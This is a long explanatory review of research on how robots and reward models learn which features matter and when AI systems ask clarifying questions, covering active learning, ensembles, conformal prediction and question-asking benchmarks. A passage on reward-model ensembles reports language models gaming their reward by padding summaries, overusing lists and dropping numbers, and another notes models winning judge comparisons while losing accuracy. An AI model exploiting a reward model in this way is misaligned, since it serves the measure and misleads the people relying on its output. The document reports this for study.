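Standard active learning could do this too, by starting from the belief the robot formed during the demonstrations and choosing questions by information gain. But if the person neglected the laptop, the robot may already be fairly sure that the laptop doesn't matter. It then spends its first questions undoing this mistake. The new method edits the belief before asking anything:

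| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught (cup upright) | Reliable | Unchanged |
| Neglected (distance to laptop) | Misleading | No opinion about the weight |
| Irrelevant (distance to apple) | May contain an accidental weight | Close to zero |

To do this, the robot summarises its belief as a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the weights. It erases the part of this belief about neglected features and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It asks the language model about each feature ten times, and pulls harder the more often the model answers that the feature is irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the laptop, so the robot, choosing by information gain, selects pairs of paths that differ in distance to the laptop.

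Merker and colleagues simulated this in two scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. In each scene, they tested every combination of one or two neglected features out of four, for a total of 20 cases. On average, the robot with the edited belief achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the kitchen, when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

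A robot that only pulled irrelevant weights towards zero did better than one using the standard method but worse than one using the full method. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about neglected features.

If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a weight that was roughly right and starts out worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis. This happened with height above the table in some of the coffee-table simulations. The person's answers can restore the weight, but the robot has to ask questions it otherwise wouldn't need. If the robot overlooks a neglected feature, it keeps the misleading belief. It doesn't revise its diagnosis as the answers come in, which Merker and colleagues leave to future work.

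Directing the person's attention can also hurt performance. In some simulations, the robot also told the person to focus on the neglected feature, and the simulated person then ignored everything else. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers kept increasing the laptop's weight but contained nothing about how to balance the laptop against the cup. The robot keeps the sum of its squared weights at or below one, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the overall size of the other weights can't exceed 0.6. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so or how people would react.

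### Twelve people and ten questions

The October study tested the two changes separately and together. Twelve people answered ten questions in each task, with or without the edited belief, and with or without a sentence naming the neglected feature. Both changes improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 for the belief and 71.92 for the sentence, both p < 0.001). Each helped about equally on its own, and the two together helped most. The sentence still helped after ten questions, although its benefit had declined in the simulations, perhaps because real people did not ignore the other features as completely as the simulated person did.

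Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, participants scored about 17 with the sentence naming the feature and about 25 without it. The edited belief made no difference to workload. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly, and their comments suggest this was because they had mixed views on naming the feature. Some liked knowing what to look at, but one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

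Merker and colleagues checked whether comparisons are less work than demonstrations by setting these scores against those from the people who had guided the arm in the May study. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but with 12 people in each group this difference was not significant (p = 0.205). The comparisons clearly saved physical effort. It is uncertain whether they also saved mental effort, since average workload excluding physical demand differed only slightly, at 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations.

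As in the May study, the experimenters gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The October participants also hadn't taught the robot beforehand; a simulated teacher had produced the faulty demonstrations, so no participant answered questions about a feature they had neglected themselves. The two studies are good evidence that a well-chosen question helps, but the evidence that the robot can choose one itself comes from simulation.

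Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat (a box stood in for the cat in the computer model of the kitchen). When the teaching had neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife much closer to it after ten questions chosen by the standard method than with the edited belief. When the teaching had neglected the direction of the blade, the two methods produced similar behaviour, because the available paths included many blade angles, which made useful comparisons easy to find.

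### Asking whether a feature matters

A robot could also ask, "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" Merker and colleagues mention this as a possible extension, with the robot asking before it requests any demonstrations. The question would address the original ambiguity directly, and people ask such questions when they are learning.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and let them ask whatever they wanted to know. In a second experiment, 18 people taught kitchen skills to a humanoid robot that asked scripted questions. The researchers distinguished three types of question:

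| Type of question | Example from the robot | Share of people's own questions | Average time to answer the robot | Participants who thought it smartest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14% | 3.3 s | 3 of 18 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 4% | 24.1 s | 2 of 18 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 82% | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 |

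About 28% of people's feature questions asked whether a feature mattered. Most of the others asked whether a feature had to have a certain value or was allowed to have one. Only 10% were open questions about what values were possible. One participant asked, "Is color the only criterion or are there other requirements?" A robot that chooses questions by information gain never asks open questions like this. People might have asked more of them if the experimenters hadn't told them not to ask about the purpose of the tasks.

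Feature questions weren't always easy to answer. Ten of the 18 participants found label questions easiest and only five chose feature questions, although the differences in ease were not significant. Some participants didn't understand the feature questions at first. Excluding those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average, far less than a demonstration. One participant couldn't answer yes or no to a question about pouring heights because the answer depended on the situation. The robot always used each type of question with the same skill, so participants' opinions of the questions may partly reflect the skill.

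People generally don't mind a robot asking them questions. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people thought a robot that asked questions was more intelligent and easier to teach than one that only received examples. But Cakmak and Thomaz note that teachers sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they consider bad. A robot that keeps asking about apples may therefore get no answer when it asks about the laptop.

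There is some evidence that people can judge whether a feature is relevant once a robot has found the right one for them. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), a robot that fails at a task gets one demonstration of the right behaviour, then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made it act that way. If it can't pick up a glass mug but would have managed with a ceramic one, it shows the person both versions and asks whether the material should matter. If the answer is no, it generates training examples with mugs of other materials, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate each one.

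In a pilot study with five people, nobody identified the cause of the robot's failures better than chance without seeing the altered scene. In the main study, with 20 people and three simulated environments, seeing it made participants significantly more accurate. When the experimenters assigned a goal that depended on the changed property, such as fetching the blue object, participants correctly refused to let the robot ignore that property 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore something that mattered.

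This search covers only properties on a known list, such as colour and shape. The participants also had their goals in writing, so the 79% may be too high for people who have to work out what they want as they go.

### Asking why a person chose

A robot can also get information about features from a choice the person has just made. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, let a simulated car ask which of two ways of driving a person preferred and then which feature was most responsible. Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference:

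P(person names feature i) ∝ exp(β × wᵢ × difference in feature i between the two options)

Suppose two coffee paths differ by 3 in laptop distance, which has a weight of 0.5, and by 0.2 in how upright the cup is, which has a weight of 2. The contributions are 1.5 and 0.4, so with β = 1 the person names the laptop about 75% of the time. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and naming one of the car's seven features can add up to 2.8 bits.

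In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently when they were asked the follow-up question. The best-fitting β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which raises the chance of picking an option that is better by half a unit of reward from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues suspect that the pairs themselves were easier to compare, because their method picks options that differ in only a few features. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. In new traffic scenes, they preferred the driving learned with the follow-up question 74% of the time.

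Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from the features people don't mention. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by colour alone, their method assumes that the other features didn't affect that choice. It creates new training pairs by swapping the values of those features between the mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. If the mushrooms have six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce 31 additional pairs. In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. Participants who explained their choices and compared individual features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose.

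This assumption conflicts with the one behind Merker and colleagues' method. Peng and colleagues treat a person's silence about the laptop as evidence that it didn't matter, but someone who forgot about it while demonstrating could also forget to mention it. Their study can't settle this, because the participants had the reward function in front of them and had practised calculating scores with it, which made their silence informative. For someone who is tired or new to the task, it would be safer to ask about an unmentioned feature before treating it as irrelevant.

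Peng and colleagues reduce the risk somewhat by swapping only the values that appear in the two options, so the robot doesn't conclude that a feature never matters. But their method can't represent a reason that isn't on its list of features. In a test with flight bookings, GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into a yes or no for each of eight known features, such as price and number of stops. If a traveller chose a flight only because it had a window seat, all eight answers would be no. The method would then swap every feature, which turns each flight into the other one, and conclude that the traveller prefers the flight they rejected. A system that checked for this contradiction would have good evidence of a missing feature, which the traveller would have named in their description.

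## Experiments with neural networks: whether their uncertainty reveals what they lack

Merker and colleagues' robot could identify a neglected feature because it had a list of features to search. A neural reward model has no such list and learns from people's comparisons how to assign rewards to raw input, such as video frames or the text of an answer. Engineers can't directly see what the network has learned to measure, so they often use its uncertainty to decide which cases to ask a person about. This reveals a missing feature only if lacking the feature makes the network less certain, and often it doesn't.

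### How a network can lack a feature

The simplest cause is that the network's input leaves the feature out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that learned to score play in Atari games from people's comparisons, on the assumption that the reward depended only on the last four frames. If a person's preference depended on something earlier, the network couldn't learn it from any number of comparisons. The person can lack information too. The standard reward for simulated robots penalises large torques, which someone watching a video can't see, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty.

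A network can also receive the right input but learn from comparisons that never tested the feature. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going in endless, identical rallies.

Finally, the network's internal representation may drop the feature. Many language reward models start from a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers. A small added network, called a head, turns those numbers into a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes designs that train only the head. If two answers produce the same numbers, every head gives them the same reward, even if a person would see an important difference. Although more comparisons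 can fill a gap in the training data, they can't restore information that never reaches the head.

### Ignorance and noise

Statisticians call a network's uncertainty epistemic when it has seen too few similar cases, and aleatoric when people answer such cases inconsistently. A single prediction of 50% could reflect either kind. More data would reduce the first but only confirm the inconsistency behind the second.

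Researchers usually separate them with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If the networks disagree, the data haven't settled the answer. Suppose four networks predict whether a person will prefer the coffee robot's detour:

| Four predictions | Average | Variance of votes | Information gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
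| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.71 bits |
| 51%, 51%, 49%, 49% | 50% | 0.25 | under 0.001 bits |

The variance of the votes is p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that favour the detour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests both this variance and information gain as ways to choose questions. A vote doesn't record how confident a network is, so the variance can't distinguish the last two rows.

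Now suppose the networks receive no information about the laptop, and distance from the laptop is unrelated to everything they receive. The person takes the detour half the time, apparently at random. With enough comparisons, every network learns to predict 50%, as in the first row. A learner that asks about cases where its networks disagree will then avoid these cases, because it has mistaken the missing feature's effect for noise. Bobu and colleagues' alarm instead treats choices that look random as a sign that something may be missing.

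### Disagreement in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks. They generated ten times as many pairs of short video clips as they needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. With 700 answers, their method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

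Disagreement contributed less to these successes than it might seem. In some tasks, asking about random pairs worked better. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) says that disagreement helped in about three quarters of tasks. Later work on simulated control was more favourable. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection methods.

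In these tasks, the true reward depended mostly on things the networks could observe. The experiments therefore tested uncertainty about the networks' parameters, which is the neural equivalent of unknown weights. They didn't test whether disagreement rises when a feature is missing.

### Disagreement in language reward models

Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on summaries of Reddit posts. They built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different sample of the comparisons. For each question, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one it estimated to be most informative. After 4,096 answers, choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% didn't help either, probably because people were inconsistent on many of those pairs.

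To find out why, they replaced the people with a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons, which let them calculate the error in each prediction. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three networks and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so a system can accurately estimate how often it errs without being able to identify which predictions are wrong.

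Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their experiment also concerned unknown parameters, since the simulated judge was a reward model and presumably relied on features that a similar network could represent. Even on this comparatively easy problem, disagreement between the networks only weakly predicted their errors.

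Recent results on choosing comparisons for language models are mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method selected prompts with the least predictable answers, then pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, avoid the collapses in general ability that random selection sometimes caused.

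*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports better results. Each of its reward models picked the best of eight answers to new prompts, and two other reward models scored the picks. The picks scored higher when the model had been trained on comparisons chosen by the paper's method than when it had been trained on those chosen by other methods, although the advantage was smaller over the strongest of these. The two studies used different selection methods and different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other.

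Other researchers use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each candidate answer and uses the bounds to decide which two to compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sometimes compares the best answer so far with the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. *RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point had the most effect on the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and that much earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for judging answers.

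All this work treats epistemic uncertainty as a shortage of comparisons. None of these selection methods can discover anything the judge doesn't consider. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models as judges instead of people. With the weakest judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

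Networks trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. Suppose three simple networks each compute a weighted sum of path length and distance from the laptop. In every training pair, one path is 2 units longer than the other and passes 1 unit farther from the laptop. The person cares only about distance from the laptop, with a weight of 2, so they pick the longer path 88% of the time.

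Training nudges the weights until they fit the answers. Length always differs by twice as much as laptop distance, so each nudge changes the weight on length twice as much. Someone then moves the laptop, and in a new pair the longer path passes 1 unit nearer to it:

| | Starting weights (length, laptop) | Final weights | Picks longer path in training | Picks longer path in new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
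| Network A | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.86, 0.28 | 88% | 81% |
| Network B | 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 88% | 77% |
| Network C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.74, 0.52 | 88% | 72% |
| Person | – | 0, 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three networks assign the higher probability to the path the person would reject. Training each network on a different sample of the comparisons wouldn't help, since every sample contains the same pattern. These networks can represent the person's goal, so an answer about the new pair would start to correct them, but they disagree too little to give the learner much reason to ask. If they couldn't represent laptop distance, even this small disagreement would vanish, because each network would end up with a weight of 1 on length, whatever its starting weight, and would predict 88% for the new pair.

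A network that represented the paths differently could disagree. If its inputs were scaled so that laptop distance varied twice as much as length, it would put most of the weight on laptop distance and predict 23% for the new pair.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested something similar with real language models. They pretrained five models of each size from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two reward models built from different pretrained models chose differently more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model agreed more often, and overrated the answers the others scored highest.

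An ensemble of reward models with varied pretraining also picked better answers. On Reddit summaries, its picks beat the original language model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But language models trained against even the more varied ensemble found errors that all its members shared. The share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members can all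 extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data.

These reward models had features for lists and length, since they clearly responded to both, but they lacked comparisons showing when adding more of either stops improving a response. This makes the result more worrying for missing features, because even a gap that a few extra comparisons could have closed produced no disagreement among the models. A language model that hadn't trained on the same human comparisons detected more of these failures than one that had.

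Developers can also use uncertainty to make a system cautious rather than to prompt a question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping a language model closer to its original behaviour when the reward model's uncertainty is high. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a training game in which one player constructs rival answers that exploit disagreement in the ensemble, and the other learns to avoid answers that are easy to exploit in this way. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can be updated with a few examples at the time of use, which could supply some missing context. However, caution based on disagreement does not protect against a mistake that every member of the ensemble makes.

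### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A learner can look for shared mistakes more directly, by showing a person the behaviour its reward model likes best. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built this into a method called ReQueST. The system first learns to generate realistic behaviour, without any information about rewards. It then invents four kinds of example and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral:

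- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch mistakes that an agent would exploit
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to learn about danger without causing any
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right during the test, close to it. The early examples showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST's high-reward examples appeared in the upper right corner, and the user labelled them neutral. The final reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. With methods that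 collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment, the reward models recognised none of the unsafe positions, and the agents failed 75% of the time.

The kind of example that mattered most depended on the task. Removing examples chosen by disagreement hurt performance in the trap task and in recognising handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, removing the low-reward examples hurt most, because the car rarely left the road unless the system deliberately simulated it doing so. In the trap and digit tasks, ReQueST did better than the simpler methods when the researchers tested the reward models under conditions that differed from training, but under the training conditions it did no better and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, training and test conditions were the same, and ReQueST still did better, mostly because the simpler methods' queries covered too narrow a range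 of situations.

ReQueST closed a gap in the reward model's training data. The reward model already received the agent's position, so it could represent the trap as soon as someone labelled it. ReQueST also needed a generator that could depict what the reward model hadn't seen. In the digit task, the reward model's initial training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers trained the generator on all ten. In the racing game, the generator compressed each image into 32 numbers, and any detail lost in compression could not appear in a generated scene.

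Reddy and colleagues used simulated users throughout. A real person looking at an invented scene might notice something that the network doesn't measure, but couldn't explain it with the labels good, unsafe and neutral.

### A robot that asks when several options remain

Ensembles measure uncertainty by comparing networks with one another, while conformal prediction compares a model's confidence with known correct answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction in KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model.

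In KnowNo, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model gives each choice a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from test cases in which someone has marked the correct choice. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the correct choice these probabilities:

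0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

The designer wants the robot to keep the correct choice at least 80% of the time. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives an error score. The designer then takes the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest, where N is the number of cases and ε is the accepted failure rate. With N = 9 and ε = 0.2, the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every choice with a probability of at least 0.30.

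If a person tells the robot to put the coffee on the small table, the model might give a score of 0.48 to the table by the window and 0.40 to the one by the sofa. Both scores pass the threshold, so the robot asks which table the person means. If the model gave 0.85 to the window table, only that choice would pass, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

The 80% figure follows from ranking the new case's error score among those of the nine old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions. The correct choice is lost only if its score comes ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time. This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a worse model has to ask more often.

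The guarantee is an average over new cases, so the robot could do well on easy instructions and badly on a rare, dangerous one. It is also an average over possible sets of test cases, so Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter calculation to make the promised rate hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each test case by the step where the model was least confident. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the description includes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In an office kitchen, a robot with a target of 85% chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks.

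Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments tested ambiguous instructions, but one tested missing context. A robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy items and disliked sweets, but the robot's language model received only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials when it could ask for help, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked on 58% of steps, while a simpler method with a similar success rate asked on 72%.

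This is good evidence that calibrated probabilities can prompt a robot to ask when it lacks a fact. But the calibration cases contained the same sort of gap. Suppose the correct choice in three of the nine cases above depended on something the model didn't know, and the three lowest probabilities it gave to correct choices were 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. The threshold drops to 0.04. A robot that gives 0.85 to one table, 0.06 to another and 0.04 to a desk now has three choices left and has to ask, even if it lacks no fact this time. Calibration accounts for how often the model lacks something but doesn't identify which cases those are.

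If the gap appears only after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies. Newer methods have the same limitation. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to work with conformal prediction, but still draws its calibration cases from the same distribution as the robot's later missions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that checks descriptions of the outcomes of a robot's possible actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys other follow-up work, which tries to separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones, or has the planner state its assumptions and revise the plan against them. Stating assumptions seems more likely to lead to a useful question, since a person can correct a wrong assumption but can't do much with a probability.

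### "An option not listed here"

KnowNo's fifth choice, that the right action isn't on the robot's list, comes close to the open question that a robot choosing by information gain never asks. If this choice remains and is correct, the person supplies an action the robot didn't think of. By giving this choice a probability, the robot estimates how likely its list is to be incomplete, and the calibration cases help set how much weight to give that estimate.

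The probability is a rough measure. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 favoured the fourth and fifth choices over the first two regardless of what they contained. KnowNo compensated for this bias by asking for help 86% of the time in the kitchen task, compared with 67% with the original model.

The choice also concerns missing actions, not missing features. Suppose the robot lists both small tables and the person replies, "Put it on the desk." The coffee ends up in the right place, but the robot doesn't learn that the tables wobble. Next week it may list the same two tables for a vase, with little doubt about either. To learn the feature, it would have to ask why the desk was better and then find a way to measure wobbling. KnowNo does neither. If a network and its copies have never received information about wobbling, it wouldn't make them disagree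 about where the vase should go.

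## Language model tests in which information is deliberately withheld

A language model can describe in words what information it lacks, which a network that outputs only a reward can't do. Researchers can therefore test whether it asks the right question. Most of them remove necessary information from a complete task and give the model the rest. For example, they might start with "Take a coffee with a lid to Anna in room 12" and delete the room number, or shorten the whole request to "Sort out a coffee for Anna". A simulated user that has the deleted facts answers the model's questions. The researchers then check whether the model asked anything, whether it asked about the missing information, and whether it stopped asking once it had enough information.

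### One missing fact

For QuestBench, Li and colleagues wrote problems that each lack at most one fact. The model picks a question from a list rather than holding a conversation, so the researchers can mark each choice right or wrong. One set contains logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, with rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn." In another, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing where all of them are. The rest are school maths problems with a number removed.

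Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025. Without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, four of the leading models of that time chose the right question this often:

| Model | Logic | Blocks | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% |

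The logic and block problems are not hard for a conventional program. A simple search that works backwards from the goal for up to ten steps finds the right question in nearly all the logic puzzles and 94% of the block problems.

A model might choose the wrong question because it couldn't solve the problem even with all the facts. To test this, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On the block problems, this raised Gemini's score from 47% to 54%. On the logic puzzles, it made almost no difference to any model, so the models often couldn't tell which fact was missing even from puzzles they could solve when given every fact. On the block problems, the models also rarely chose "not sure" when it was an option.

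Huang and colleagues found that newer models solved nearly all of this test's maths problems in equation form, even with several numbers removed at once, so the team had to write a harder set with more variables and longer chains of dependence. The logic puzzles remained difficult when more than one fact was missing.

### Several missing facts

This extension, MT-InfoSeek, appeared in August 2026. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge. The models tested include GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models, and some of the tests also include Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model asks one question per turn, receives the answer, and decides whether to ask another or give its solution.

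To score this, Huang and colleagues need to know how many facts a problem really lacks. Their example is a guessing game in which the model knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves four candidates:

| | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

(Some sharks bear live young, but the table counts this one as an egg-layer.) A set of facts is sufficient if learning them identifies the animal whatever the answers are. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller set would do. Here the minimal set contains all three facts, because the turtle can't be distinguished from the shark without knowing about gills, from the dolphin without knowing about eggs, or from the penguin without knowing about feathers. The problem is therefore missing three facts, a number that Huang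 and colleagues call k.

Some animals can be identified with fewer questions. Asking about gills is enough to identify a shark, whereas a turtle takes all three questions in any order. Huang and colleagues give the penguin as their three-question case, but a "yes" about feathers would identify it immediately. They test every possible answer to each problem, so a model gains nothing by always guessing "dolphin".

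The models nearly always detected that something was missing. When asked how many facts a logic puzzle lacked, they answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles. But when two facts were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked out the right pair in more than 40% of these puzzles, or the right three facts in more than 20% of the puzzles that lacked three. Giving the models the number of missing facts helped only a little.

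In full conversations, models often stopped asking before they had enough information. When a logic puzzle lacked one fact, models that asked better first three questions also tended to gather the information they needed (correlation 0.60 across models). With three missing facts, this correlation disappeared, and the models that did best kept asking for longer. A poor first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which the model first asked about a relevant fact in its second question ended with enough information almost as often (within five percentage points) as those in which it did so in its first.

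Models were more likely to go on to gather all the missing information if their written reasoning mentioned the relevant facts before their first question, even if that question was about something else. Remarking that the problem was incomplete made almost no difference. So for these puzzles, having some idea of what is missing predicts success better than a general sense that something is missing, which is more common.

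### Asking and answering are different skills

A score for the final answer may not show whether a model collected the facts it needed. In MediQ, an earlier medical test, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone. MT-InfoSeek therefore has a separate score, called final sufficiency, for whether the facts a model collected are enough to determine the answer.

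A model can score well at using information but poorly at asking for it, and the reverse also happens. On the logic puzzles, models answered correctly when given all the missing facts, so their failures were in asking for those facts. In games of Twenty Questions, models whose questions were about equally informative still differed a good deal in how often they named the right object. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished conversation, stronger models identified the object more reliably, so the weaker ones had failed to use information they already had.

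The order of the questions can also affect accuracy. In the medical problems, a finding often determines what to ask next. For example, a doctor examines a patient with sudden pelvic pain differently from one who has had it for months. Models that collected all the necessary facts but in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers than models that followed the order in the clinical guideline. Some of this effect remained even when the prompt contained the guideline.

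### Vague requests with nothing to suggest asking

In MT-InfoSeek, the model knows that it may ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do with ordinary requests. The researchers kept 4,930 of more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant because these were complete enough to work with. Language models labelled what each user wanted done (the intent) and how they wanted it done (the details). The researchers then made two vaguer versions of each request to form a benchmark called VagueBench.

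For example, a user asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The intent-vague version keeps the details but doesn't ask for a summary: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The fully vague version is "Help me work on this article." On average, intent-vague requests retain 77% of the original information, and fully vague requests retain 19%.

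The test set has 250 complete requests and both vague versions of each. The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question. Zhang and colleagues report this figure on complete requests for only one model, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model | Complete | Intent-vague | Fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2.4% | 3.6% |
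| GPT-oss-120B | – | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask when needed | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, asking when its uncertainty is high | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% |

No model asked about more than 11% of the vague requests, and larger models were not consistently better. The two bottom rows are more informative about noticing. An instruction that encouraged questions made Qwen ask far more often, but it asked slightly more about complete requests than about intent-vague ones. A method that decides when to ask from the model's own uncertainty barely separated them either. Both changes made the model more willing to ask without making it much better at telling when a question was needed. (A version that Zhang and colleagues trained to ask did learn the difference.)

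Whether a model was wrong to answer directly depends on the request. For "Help me work on this article", almost anyone would ask what kind of help the person wants. For the intent-vague version, a summary is a good guess, and five bullet points would probably satisfy the user. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of a sample of intent-vague requests called for a question, but unlike the models, they had the complete request beside the vague one and could see exactly what was missing.

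Zhang and colleagues scored how well each final answer covered the user's intent and details, from 0 to 1. Without encouragement to ask questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. Just over half of the drop therefore came from the details that users left out.

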